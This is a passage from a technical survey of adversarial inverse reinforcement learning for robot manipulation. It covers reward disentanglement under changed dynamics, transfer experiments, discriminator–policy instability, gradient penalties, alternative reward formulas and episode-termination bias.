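Under these premises, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it is disentangled under all dynamics. The proof starts with the third premise, which implies that the two rewards differ by a shaping term, γ × (average of Φ(s′)) − Φ(s). Neither reward depends on the action, so this term can't either. All the states that the robot can reach from s in one step must then have the same potential Φ.

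Decomposability extends this equality to the whole environment. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the robot can reach either in one step from some common state. Dynamics are decomposable if chains of these links connect all states. The potential is then the same everywhere, so the shaping term is constant.

The two routes round the post show what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose the gripper has to move at every step. The first waypoints on the left and right are linked, but no chain connects them to the start or the handle. A state-only reward could therefore add 1 at each first waypoint and −0.9 at the start. These additions change either route's return by −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the demonstrations fit as well as before. A new robot that can stand still would stop at a waypoint and never touch the handle, collecting 1 per step for a total return of 8.1. If the training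 robot could also stand still, every state would be linked to its successors, and the demonstrations would rule this reward out, because an expert following it would have stopped at the waypoint.

To learn such a reward, Fu and colleagues split the function f inside the discriminator into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

In f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), g is the reward and h absorbs the shaping. At the end of training, f equals the advantage, which under deterministic dynamics is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). The two expressions have the same form, so if the dynamics are also decomposable, g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. A robot in a new environment uses g and discards h. When the dynamics are random, f is only a one-sample estimate of the advantage, and g is no longer guaranteed to equal the true reward up to a constant.

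A second theorem proves the converse, that if the true reward is state-only, any reward that is disentangled under all dynamics must be state-only too. The proof uses a robot that alternates between a central state and either a good or a bad one. Rewarding the action "go to the good state" works under the original dynamics, but if the effects of the two actions are swapped, the robot keeps going to the bad state.

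### Repairs to the conditions

Cao and colleagues found that decomposability is not sufficient under some readings of its definition. For example, suppose a machine has only one action, which leads at random to any state. All its states are linked, but watching it reveals nothing about its reward because it never makes a choice. Cao and colleagues proved that decomposability is the right condition if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states.

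In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a different condition, on the rank of the transition matrix under the expert's policy. Their argument averages over the expert's actions, which removes the comparison between actions that identifies the reward. Their counterexample to decomposability has three states. From the middle state, the robot moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, and it can never leave either outer state. They conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward in this case. But if three separate deterministic actions produce the three outcomes, Cao and colleagues' condition holds and the reward is identifiable.

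Zhang and colleagues found that training the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that adds an entropy bonus, made AIRL better at imitation but gave it rewards that transferred poorly. They argue that if the expert did not maximise entropy but the learner does, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. This explanation is incomplete, because AIRL's own training signal, f − log π, contains an entropy bonus whichever method trains the policy. Their experiments are more persuasive. They learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has no built-in entropy bonus, and then trained the new policy with SAC. In five transfers between simulated mazes and between four-legged robots, the results came close to those of SAC trained on the true reward.

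Collecting demonstrations in more than one environment can also narrow the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics, or different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant, even if it depends on actions. Demonstrations on a stiff drawer and a loose one could in principle serve this purpose. If the two environments are too similar, however, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

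These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that conditions developed under that assumption cannot guarantee transfer when the learner has only demonstrations. They also give an algorithm that learns transferable rewards from several experts' demonstrations, with guarantees that hold with high probability.

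### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested their theory on randomly generated problems with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward, while the version whose reward also depended on actions recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward performed optimally, while the other policy did only slightly better than random actions.

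The two larger tests used simulated physics. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It passes a wall on the left during training but has to pass it on the right in the test. In the second, the four-legged ant from the imitation benchmarks learns to run forwards, and in the test its two front legs are shrunk and disabled. For each learned reward, Fu and colleagues trained a new policy in the altered environment. They also tried the policy from generative adversarial imitation without retraining. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

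| What was transferred | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level reward, with actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory-level reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, with actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial imitation policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The other learned rewards and the copied policy led the point along its old path into the wall, as in the blocked-route example. For the ant, the state-only reward achieved only 41 per cent of the true reward's score, so it was useful but not correct. With it, the ant turned round and crawled on its two hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. With the alternatives, it did not move forwards at all.

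Network design may have contributed to AIRL's success. Its reward term g was a linear function of its inputs, which has limited capacity to encode a particular path or gait, while the competing discriminators were two-layer networks. This makes the comparison with the other methods harder to interpret, but it does not explain the difference between the two AIRL versions, because both used a linear g.

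Leaving actions out also hurt performance in the imitation benchmarks, where the environment did not change. State-only AIRL scored 891.9 on Half-Cheetah, less than half of AIRL's score with actions, and 1089.3 on Ant, 12 per cent lower than with actions. The state-only form is therefore a poor default if the robot will stay in its training environment.

### Whether the premises hold for a robot arm

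The premise that the true reward depends only on the state is doubtful for tasks that involve contact. A state-only reward can depend on speed if the state includes joint velocities, but a single camera image does not show speed. Force is harder to capture, because motor torque is an action and pressing harder on a rigid surface hardly changes the arm's position. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang et al., 2023) gives the example of a window-cleaning robot that must wipe hard enough to remove dirt but not so hard that it breaks the glass. A state-only reward can express this only if the state includes something like a force-sensor reading.

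The alternative is to keep actions in the reward and restrict the shaping in some other way. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this with a potential based on empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent's actions have on its future states. If the true reward depends only on the state, a reward that includes actions cannot be right under all dynamics, but a robot that will face only a few kinds of change may not need it to be.

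Decomposability is easier to satisfy. An arm can usually hold still, which links each state to the next, even before an irreversible step such as snapping a part into place. The condition fails while an object is falling, because no action can pause the fall, and a learned reward can then shift value between stages of the fall. The assumption of deterministic dynamics is less accurate, since grippers slip and objects roll.

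Demonstrations are least likely to satisfy the premise that the learned reward gives the correct advantage for every action in every state. Thirty recordings of a drawer being opened contain no information about most of the states a relocated arm will pass through.

### Rewards that peak on the demonstrations

Szot and colleagues tested what happens in those unrecorded states. In their simplest task, a point has to reach the centre of a plane, and four demonstrations approach it along the arms of an X. AIRL, with a state-only reward and a shaping network, learned a high reward on the X and a uniformly low one elsewhere, so a new policy starting between the arms had almost nothing to guide it. After five million training steps, it ended an average of 0.53 from the goal, with wide variation between runs. The average distance from the goal was 0.08 when the policy started from the original starting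 points.

The problem comes from the objective, which scores the reward on how well it separates the expert's states from the policy's and does not require the reward to rise gradually towards the goal. An imprecise estimate of the normaliser Z is not the cause, because the average distance was still 0.36 when Szot and colleagues ran maximum-entropy IRL with Z computed exactly on a grid. The AIRL reward did peak near the right place, and with 15 million steps the new policy found the peak and finished at a distance of 0.08, but a robot could rarely practise for that many steps.

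BC-IRL trains the reward on a different objective. The policy takes a training step on the current reward, and the algorithm measures the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's. It then differentiates this error back through the training step to find how the reward should change. Each update therefore changes the reward so that training on it makes the policy act more like the expert, including from states that the policy reached by exploring. In the plane, the learned reward was a smooth bowl centred on the goal, and new policies finished at a distance of 0.04 from the goal.

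Szot and colleagues ran a test closer to manipulation, in which a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints had to bring its gripper within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations covered targets in a cube with 20-centimetre sides. The researchers then enlarged the cube and either trained a new policy on the learned reward or reused the old policy unchanged. The table gives success rates in per cent.

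| Side of the target cube | BC-IRL reward, new policy | AIRL reward, new policy | AIRL policy, reused | Behaviour cloning, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100 | 96 | 89 | 86 |
| 40 cm | 100 | 94 | 57 | 56 |
| 55 cm | 76 | 34 | 38 | 35 |

At 40 centimetres, training on the AIRL reward succeeds far more often than reusing a policy, which is the benefit IRL is meant to provide. At 55 centimetres, the reward is no more useful than a cloned policy. The dynamics are the same throughout, so a theorem about changing dynamics does not guarantee that the reward will transfer here. BC-IRL does better, but its performance also declines, and it works only with reinforcement learning methods whose updates are differentiable with respect to the reward, which excludes SAC. The task is also limited to reaching for a point, which involves no contact or grasping.

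### Habits that only some demonstrators share

Differences between demonstrators can also cause errors. Suppose one demonstrator supplies most of the recordings and always approaches the handle from above. A discriminator trained on the pooled data can learn to associate height above the handle with expert behavior, although height has nothing to do with opening the drawer. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) treats such features as spurious correlations and adds a penalty against them.

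The penalty requires a separate dataset for each demonstrator. For each dataset, the algorithm multiplies the discriminator's output by a number w and computes the slope of the classification loss with respect to w at w = 1. The penalty is the square of that slope. It is zero when scaling the output up or down would not reduce the loss on any demonstrator's data. Relying on a feature that predicts expertise for one person but not for another generally incurs a penalty, while relying on one that works equally well for everyone does not.

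Ovinnikov and colleagues tested this on five simulated walking and running robots, with ten demonstrations each, which they varied by adding noise to the expert's actions. They learned a reward, changed the robot's body mass and trained a new policy. These are the scores on the true reward, averaged over five training runs.

| Robot | AIRL | AIRL with a smoothness penalty | AIRL with the invariance penalty |
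|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1194 | 1880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3388 | 4163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3383 | 3335 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2046 | 4389 | 4478 |
| Humanoid | 4452 | 1789 | 5108 |

Together, the two penalties help greatly on most robots. The smoothness penalty, which limits how steeply the output changes with the input, accounts for most of the gain on Walker, Hopper and Half-Cheetah. The invariance penalty clearly adds to the gain only on Humanoid, since scores on Ant and Walker vary widely between runs. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, and they name the lack of an automatic way to do this as the method's main limitation.

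None of these robots manipulates objects, and random noise only crudely approximates the differences between people. The penalty also cannot remove a habit that all demonstrators share, such as nudging the cabinet before pulling, because the habit predicts expertise equally well in every dataset.

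## Why discriminator and policy destabilise each other, and what a gradient penalty does

The smoothness penalty got AIRL working on several of Ovinnikov and colleagues' robots, but researchers originally added it to adversarial learning because training a discriminator and a policy against each other often fails to converge. The usual argument is that early in training the policy's behaviour hardly overlaps with the expert's, so a capable discriminator separates the two perfectly. Its output is then almost the same for everything the policy does, or changes sharply over a tiny distance. A policy learns only from differences in reward, so it gets little guidance, and what it does learn soon goes out of date because the discriminator changes at every update. A penalty on steep slopes should keep the reward informative.

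This argument treats three faults as one, though they need different remedies. Saturation means the reward is too flat to learn from. Non-stationarity means the reward changes while the policy is still learning from it. Cycling means the two networks keep adjusting to each other and circle the solution without reaching it, which can happen even if the reward is never flat.

### Saturation and a moving reward

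Thirty demonstrations of a drawer opening form thirty curves in a state space with dozens of dimensions, and an untrained arm almost never reaches a state on any of them. Arjovsky and Bottou proved in 2017 that if two sets of data lie in separate regions, or on thin surfaces that do not line up, some discriminator tells them apart without error and has zero slope at every data point.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, tested whether this happens in imitation learning. They used adversarial motion priors (AMP) to train a simulated humanoid to walk from recorded clips. After 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, they froze the policy and retrained the discriminator to tell its motion from the recordings. The discriminator reached 100 per cent accuracy within 75 iterations, and both its slope and its output on the policy's motion fell to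 zero. The policy's motion was therefore still separable from the recordings after 5 million samples, well past the start of training.

How much this hurts depends on the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. Write u for log D − log(1 − D), the network's raw output before it is converted to a probability. Suppose two attempts at the drawer get u = −8 and u = −10. The reward −log(1 − D) from generative adversarial imitation learning gives them 0.00034 and 0.00005, which are practically equal. AIRL uses u itself as the reward, so the attempts differ by 2. That difference may be mostly noise, because the classification loss on the policy's data is also −log(1 − D), so training barely corrects errors in the gap between −8 and −10.

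If every action gets the same reward, the policy has no signal to learn from, at least when all attempts have the same length. A policy-gradient method raises the probability of each sampled action in proportion to its return. When all returns are equal, the updates cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to 1.

In the retraining test, the discriminator has a fixed target and enough time to train. In ordinary training, it takes only a few steps before the policy changes, so it may never become perfect. Diwan and colleagues suggest that this is one reason adversarial methods work as well as they do, but they call the question open.

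To test for non-stationarity, Diwan and colleagues froze the walking policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training the discriminator. The frozen policy's rewards varied widely across rollouts, though less when the policy had trained for longer. Some of that variation must come from differences between the rollouts, which the experiment doesn't separate from changes in the discriminator. In another test, they added increasing amounts of noise to the recorded motion. The discriminator's average output fell with distance from the recordings, as it should, but its standard deviation was large compared with its mean at every distance. That test used unmodified AMP, and the AMP settings they list include a gradient penalty.

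A changing reward can also degrade a policy that starts out well. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) initialised some policies by behaviour cloning. These policies usually got worse quickly because their first updates relied on an untrained discriminator and an untrained value network. In most environments, the cloning brought very little overall gain.

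### Cycling in a game with one parameter on each side

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, isolated cycling in a game small enough to solve by hand. Put in terms of a robot, the expert always holds the gripper at height 0 and the policy holds it at height θ. The discriminator is a straight line of slope ψ, so the reward at height x is ψx. (The original has the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the result.)

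The policy climbs the reward, so θ changes at the rate ψ. The discriminator widens the gap between the expert's reward, which is 0, and the policy's, which is ψθ, so ψ changes at the rate −θ. With step size h, one simultaneous update is

θ_new = θ + hψ and ψ_new = ψ − hθ.

The solution is θ = ψ = 0, with the gripper at the expert's height and a flat reward. Suppose training starts with the gripper too high, at θ = 1, and a flat reward. The reward's slope turns negative and pushes the gripper down. The slope is steepest when the gripper reaches 0, so the gripper overshoots, and the slope starts to flatten only after that. The same overshoot then happens from the other side.

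Squaring and adding the two updates gives

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²).

At a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by 1 per cent per step. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, and the discriminator and policy have circled the solution about one and a half times. These figures assume that the discriminator maximises a plain difference of average outputs. The usual classification loss halves the rates of change near the solution, so the distance grows by a factor of only about 1.13 over 100 steps. A smaller step slows the growth without stopping it. Mescheder and colleagues found that when the updates alternate instead of happening together, the discriminator and policy circle the solution in stable orbits.

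The trouble is that nothing pushes the slope towards zero. When the gripper is at the expert's height, every line gives the two the same score, so the discriminator has no reason to prefer the flat one. Adding a penalty of ψ²/2 supplies the missing push:

ψ_new = ψ − h(θ + ψ).

Each step now multiplies the distance by √(1 − h + h²) on average, which is 0.954 at a step size of 0.1. After 100 steps the distance is about 0.009 of its original value, varying slightly with the starting point.

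The game is relevant to robots because this kind of cycling occurs only when data are sparse, and a few dozen demonstrations are very sparse. Mescheder and colleagues cite a proof that if the expert's and the policy's data both spread smoothly over the whole space, training without a penalty converges when it starts near the solution and takes small enough steps. In image generation, the generator receives the discriminator's slope directly, whereas reinforcement learning estimates it from sampled actions. If the policy draws its heights from a bell curve centred on θ, the average policy gradient on the reward ψx is exactly ψ, so the game still applies, apart from sampling noise. The game leaves out time, since a real policy has to act for a hundred steps and its reward depends on how the dynamics respond to its actions.

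### Two gradient penalties

A function is k-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs, its outputs differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. If a reward is 1-Lipschitz and its input is gripper height in centimetres, raising the gripper by 2 centimetres changes the reward by at most 2. If height is in metres, the same movement changes the reward by at most 0.02, so how strict the limit is depends on how the inputs are scaled.

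Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, introduced the penalty that most later work uses. An earlier method had limited the discriminator's slope by clipping every weight to a small range. They found that clipping pushed the network towards oversimplified functions and made its training gradients explode or vanish. Since a differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient has a length of at most 1 everywhere, they penalised the gradient directly. The interpolated penalty is

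λ × average of (‖∇u(x̂)‖ − 1)², with x̂ = εx_E + (1 − ε)x_π.

Here x_E is a sample of expert data, x_π is a sample from the policy, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and λ is the penalty's strength, set to 10. The point x̂ lies on the straight line between the two samples. The penalty uses these lines because the best possible discriminator of this type has a slope of exactly 1 along lines joining suitably matched pairs, although the algorithm pairs its samples at random.

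The penalty made image generation far more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with and without their method. At a moderate threshold for image quality, 147 designs succeeded only with it, 42 succeeded both ways, 11 failed both ways, and none succeeded only without it.

The data-point penalty, which Mescheder and colleagues recommend, is simpler:

(λ/2) × average of ‖∇u(x_E)‖² over the expert's data.

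This penalty pulls the discriminator's slope towards 0 rather than 1, and only at the data. In the one-parameter game, it is the ψ²/2 term with λ = 1. Mescheder and colleagues proved that it gives local convergence even when the data fill only a thin region of the space, and that the same penalty on the policy's samples also works. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains that once the policy's samples coincide with the expert's, any remaining slope there will move the policy away again.

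The interpolated penalty lacks this guarantee. In the game, the line has slope ψ everywhere, so the penalty is λ(|ψ| − 1)², which is smallest at a slope of 1 or −1, but the solution needs a slope of 0. The penalty therefore pushes a gripper away from the right height even when it is already there. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) proposes a one-sided version, (max{0, ‖∇u‖ − 1})², which penalises only slopes above 1 and is less sensitive to the choice of λ. This version doesn't pull the slope away from 0, but it has no effect near the solution, so the game still cycles there as it does without a penalty.

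Both kinds of penalty apply only at the points the algorithm samples. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that the interpolated penalty cannot cover the whole input space in any finite amount of training, and that it leaves large parts unchecked. For a robot, many of the points it checks are physically impossible. The midpoint between an expert state with the drawer open and a policy state with the gripper still at rest has the drawer half open and nothing near it. A gradient penalty did not prevent the late fall in success in Han and colleagues' block-pushing task on a real arm.

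### Steep rewards and the value function

A second argument for smooth rewards, unrelated to cycling, comes from reusing old experience. An off-policy method keeps past rollouts in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. It relies on a value network that learns partly from its own predictions, because the target for each state is the reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state.

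Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, concluded that such methods perform well only if the reward is locally Lipschitz, meaning its slope stays limited around the data. In their tests, discriminators without this constraint gave the worst results. How consistently the reward satisfied the constraint also strongly predicted how well the policy imitated the expert.

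Their theory describes what they call compounding variations, in which small differences between states turn into huge differences in value. The mechanism is a geometric series. Suppose the reward is k-Lipschitz, and one step of the robot's motion multiplies the gap between two nearby situations by at most C. The rewards after t steps can then differ by k × Cᵗ per unit of the original gap, and discounting multiplies this by γᵗ. The values can differ by up to

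k × (1 + γC + (γC)² + …).

Over a 100-step task with γ = 0.99, the sum in brackets is about 9 if C is 0.9, about 63 if C is 1, and about 57,000 if C is 1.1. Limiting k keeps the total down but doesn't change C. A gripper that just catches the handle and one that just misses it will be in very different situations a second later, so C can be large in manipulation. Blondé and colleagues' guarantees also assume that the dynamics and the policy are smooth, and contact makes this assumption less plausible for the dynamics.

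### Does training need a gradient penalty?

Orsini and colleagues tested the claim on a larger scale, using ten combinations of task and dataset. Each had 11 demonstrations, of which they kept only every twentieth step. Five tasks were simulated walking and running. The others used a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door and hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks had demonstrations from both people and trained policies. The researchers sampled more than 50 design choices at random, including seven ways to regularise the discriminator, and compared them by roughly the best result expected from 13 random configurations.

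Spectral normalisation performed best overall. It divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the most that matrix can stretch any input, so no layer's weights can increase distances. With common activation functions, this makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz everywhere, including at points the algorithm never samples. The gradient penalty performed slightly worse, level with two regularisers that are not specific to adversarial training, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and weight decay (which shrinks the weights). On the four easiest tasks (half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant), a well-tuned method performed excellently without a regulariser.

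These results contradict the claim that the penalty is indispensable. Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also limit the discriminator's slope, though less directly. Dropout at rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r, so the best dropout setting in the large study (50 per cent of inputs and 75 per cent of hidden units) would divide the bound for a network with one hidden layer by eight, unless the weights grew to compensate. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the original claim much weaker, because almost any method of reducing overfitting then counts as a Lipschitz constraint.

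A low discriminator learning rate can serve the same purpose as a gradient penalty. Without an explicit regulariser, Orsini and colleagues got the best results with a discriminator learning rate of 10⁻⁶, more than a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy's learning algorithm. Blondé and colleagues could have missed this because, according to Orsini and colleagues, they mostly varied the regulariser within a single configuration. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that hard tasks require some restraint on the discriminator, and that a gradient penalty is one good way to provide it.

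These results also cast doubt on cycling as the main obstacle in practice. Spectral normalisation did best, even though it only caps the slope at 1 and so would not stop the one-parameter game from cycling. For the gradient penalty, a target slope of 1 did slightly better than 0 in most environments, although 0 was much better for hammering with human demonstrations. It was also best to use a large replay buffer, so that the discriminator trained on as much of the policy's past data as possible. But in the game, training the discriminator on a running average of past positions makes the swings grow, because it corrects for where the gripper used to be.

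Overfitting explains the pattern better. Regularisation helped more with human demonstrations than with those from trained policies, and human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and lower learning rates. People pause and vary their movements, and a large network can memorise those quirks. On the two tasks with human data, the loss that worked best treats the policy's rollouts as unlabelled rather than as wrong, since some may already be as good as the expert's.

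Orsini and colleagues found that inserting log π into the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method. AIRL's shaping network made little difference. However, they scored only the policies, not whether the reward transferred, which was why Fu and colleagues had added both features. In Ovinnikov and colleagues' transfer tests, the smoothness penalty helped AIRL on four robots but hurt it on Humanoid.

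### Where the reward ought to be steep

Smoothness is a drawback when a small movement separates success from failure. In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback in traffic simulation, where each simulated vehicle learns to drive like recorded ones. They found that an ordinary discriminator gives a well-driven car a lower score because two of its neighbours have collided. Their solution scores how the car fits the road separately from how it interacts with each neighbour, and leaves out interactions between neighbours.

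They then added gradient penalties to both designs. The table lists scores for overall realism and for how closely the collision and off-road rates match those of real traffic. Higher scores are better.

| Discriminator and measure | No penalty | Interpolated penalty | Data-point penalty, expert data | Data-point penalty, policy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, overall realism | 0.7674 | 0.7723 | 0.7776 | 0.7706 |
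| Ordinary, collisions | 0.9494 | 0.9538 | 0.9704 | 0.9484 |
| Ordinary, leaving the road | 0.9464 | 0.9322 | 0.9370 | 0.9258 |
| Decomposed, overall realism | 0.7889 | 0.7865 | 0.7861 | 0.7840 |
| Decomposed, collisions | 0.9837 | 0.9796 | 0.9734 | 0.9743 |
| Decomposed, leaving the road | 0.9529 | 0.9441 | 0.9493 | 0.9469 |

The penalties helped the ordinary discriminator overall and harmed the decomposed one. Guo and colleagues attribute the harm to smooth functions blurring sharp events, such as a collision or a wheel going over the kerb. The scores for leaving the road fit this explanation well, because every penalty lowered them for both designs. The collision scores fit it less well, since two of the three penalties improved them for the ordinary discriminator. The differences are small. The penalty strength was 1 throughout, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm.

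No study here has run the same test on manipulation, but it is reasonable to infer that contact causes the same problem. A fingertip touching a drawer handle is almost the same input as one a millimetre away, but only the touching fingertip can open the drawer.

Limiting the reward's gradient can make the policy much less precise than the demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator inserts a peg with a typical sideways error of half a millimetre, and the learned reward f can change by at most 1 per centimetre. The sharpest peak f can have at the hole is then −|x|, where x is the sideways error in centimetres. A policy that maximises f plus entropy chooses positions with probability proportional to exp(−|x|), so its average error is one centimetre. If the network's input is in millimetres, the same limit gives an average error of one millimetre. This may partly explain why Orsini and colleagues found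 that a regulariser's effect depended strongly on how they normalised the observations in some environments. Including a force or touch reading in the input would also help, because contact would then change the input by a large amount.

### Bounded rewards and faster convergence

A different formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward can also steady the policy's learning, with no change to the discriminator itself. The simplest option is clipping, which caps the reward's size. In the large ablation study, clipping clearly helped only the formula −u × exp(u), which gives about −742 at u = 5. It helped −log(1 − D) slightly and the other formulas not at all.

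Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a better formula automatically. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combined and altered existing formulas written as code. The search trained a policy with each candidate on a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders, and kept the candidates whose policies came closest to the expert's behaviour. After 200 candidates and three hours the best formula was

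r = 0.5 × sigmoid(u) × (tanh(u) + 1),

where sigmoid(u) is D. It rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. Where expert and policy are equally common, at u = 0, it gives 0.25, and at u = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with near-random behaviour, it gives 0.002. The formula −log(1 − D) gives 0.69 and 0.13 at the same points, so it pays near-random behaviour 18 per cent of what it pays a perfect match, compared with less than 1 per cent for the new formula.

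They also compared the two formulas under different regularisers on three arcade games, including the one used for the search. Scores are scaled so that 0 equals random play and 1 equals the expert.

| Reward formula | No regulariser | Weight decay | Entropy bonus | Spectral normalisation | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Formula found by search | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

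With the standard formula, every regulariser made the results worse. Spectral normalisation, the best option in the large ablation study, was by far the worst here. Chirra and colleagues had taken their settings from that study, so its ranking evidently does not carry over to tasks this different. The new formula gives better results in three of the five columns, but it has no convergence guarantee because it does not correspond to any known measure of distance between policy and expert.

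Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove a guarantee for another design, which penalises the square of the reward, averaged over the expert's and the learner's data, and also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. With N demonstrations and K practice episodes, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N. In the earlier guarantees they list for experts that act partly at random, with similarly general reward and value functions, the error shrinks only as one over the square root of the amount of data, so a tenfold reduction would take a hundred times the data rather than ten times.

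The faster rate does not depend on smoothness. Zhou and colleagues note that their penalty limits the reward's size but need not limit its slope, so the peg example would not pose the same problem. However, their error measure includes the two penalties at fixed strengths, so a policy can do well on that measure and still fall short of the expert on the task.

### Removing the second player

If the instability comes from training two networks against each other, one can learn the reward first and keep it fixed. Diwan and colleagues' method, NEAR, does this. It adds random noise to the expert's recorded motion and trains a network to point from each noisy sample back towards the original. The network's output serves as a measure of closeness to the expert's data, and it is defined well beyond the recordings because the noisy samples extend that far. The policy uses this measure as its reward.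 It starts with a version learned from heavy noise, which gives guidance far from the expert's data, and moves to sharper versions learned from less noise as it improves.

They compared NEAR with AMP on a simulated humanoid, with five training runs per motion. The table gives the average distance in metres between the policy's pose and the expert's (lower is better), with the standard deviation across runs.

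| Motion (number of recorded clips) | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

NEAR usually produced smoother motion, but its poses were no closer to the expert's, and it did clearly worse with a single clip. It also varied more between runs on five of the six motions, which is surprising for a method meant to reduce instability. Part of the reason may be that the algorithm switches to sharper versions of its reward during training. The return often drops after a switch because some of the policy's motion lies where the new version is poorly defined. Learning how the expert's data are distributed also takes more data than learning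 to classify them, which is a disadvantage with only a few dozen demonstrations.

Other methods represent the reward and the policy with a single network. IQ-Learn, for example, learns one function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. In the maximum-entropy model, this function determines the policy, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from it gives the reward, so training doesn't have to keep up with changes in a second network. Chirra and colleagues describe the results of such methods as mixed, with adversarial variants often doing as well or better.

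Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the loop altogether. They first train a diffusion policy to imitate the expert. The policy generates actions by gradually removing noise, and so learns which way to change any action to make it more like the expert's. For a maximum-entropy expert, that direction is also the slope of Q with respect to the action, up to a known correction. Their method fits Q to these slopes, computes the value function from Q, and subtracts to get the reward. They tested it on a maze and three simulated manipulation tasks: a Franka arm working in a kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and a pusher sliding a T-shaped block into place. It matched or beat the best earlier methods at recovering rewards and was usually two to three times as fast as the fastest of them.

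The reward is still ambiguous. The slopes of Q with respect to the action determine Q only up to an arbitrary function of the state, and Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations from one environment cannot remove this ambiguity. Chen and colleagues estimate the function in a separate stage, so their estimate has to rely on information other than the expert's choices. The method also uses only recorded data, so it does nothing about drift until somebody trains a new policy on the finished reward.

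## Errors of the adversarial reward that a gradient penalty does not correct

A smooth discriminator can still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a discriminator with a gradient penalty on 600 human demonstrations of a simulated arm reaching for blocks and pushing them together. The arm failed completely until they changed how the reward treated the end of an episode. A discriminator can also base its reward on the lighting instead of the behaviour, learn to give the robot's own successes low rewards, or end training with a reward that cannot be used to train a new policy.

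### Rewards that depend on how long an episode lasts

In many tasks the episode ends when the robot succeeds or when something goes badly wrong, and the robot in effect receives a reward of zero for every later step. Ending the episode therefore lowers the robot's total reward if all other rewards are positive, as with −log(1 − D), and raises it if they are all negative, as with log D.

Suppose an episode ends when the middle drawer opens or when the arm knocks the cabinet over. The table shows total rewards without discounting.

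| Reward formula | Opens the drawer in 20 steps, D = 0.5 | Hovers for 100 steps, D = 0.3 | Knocks the cabinet over in 3 steps, D = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 13.9 | 35.7 | 0.2 |
| log D | −13.9 | −120.4 | −9.0 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | −84.7 | −8.8 |

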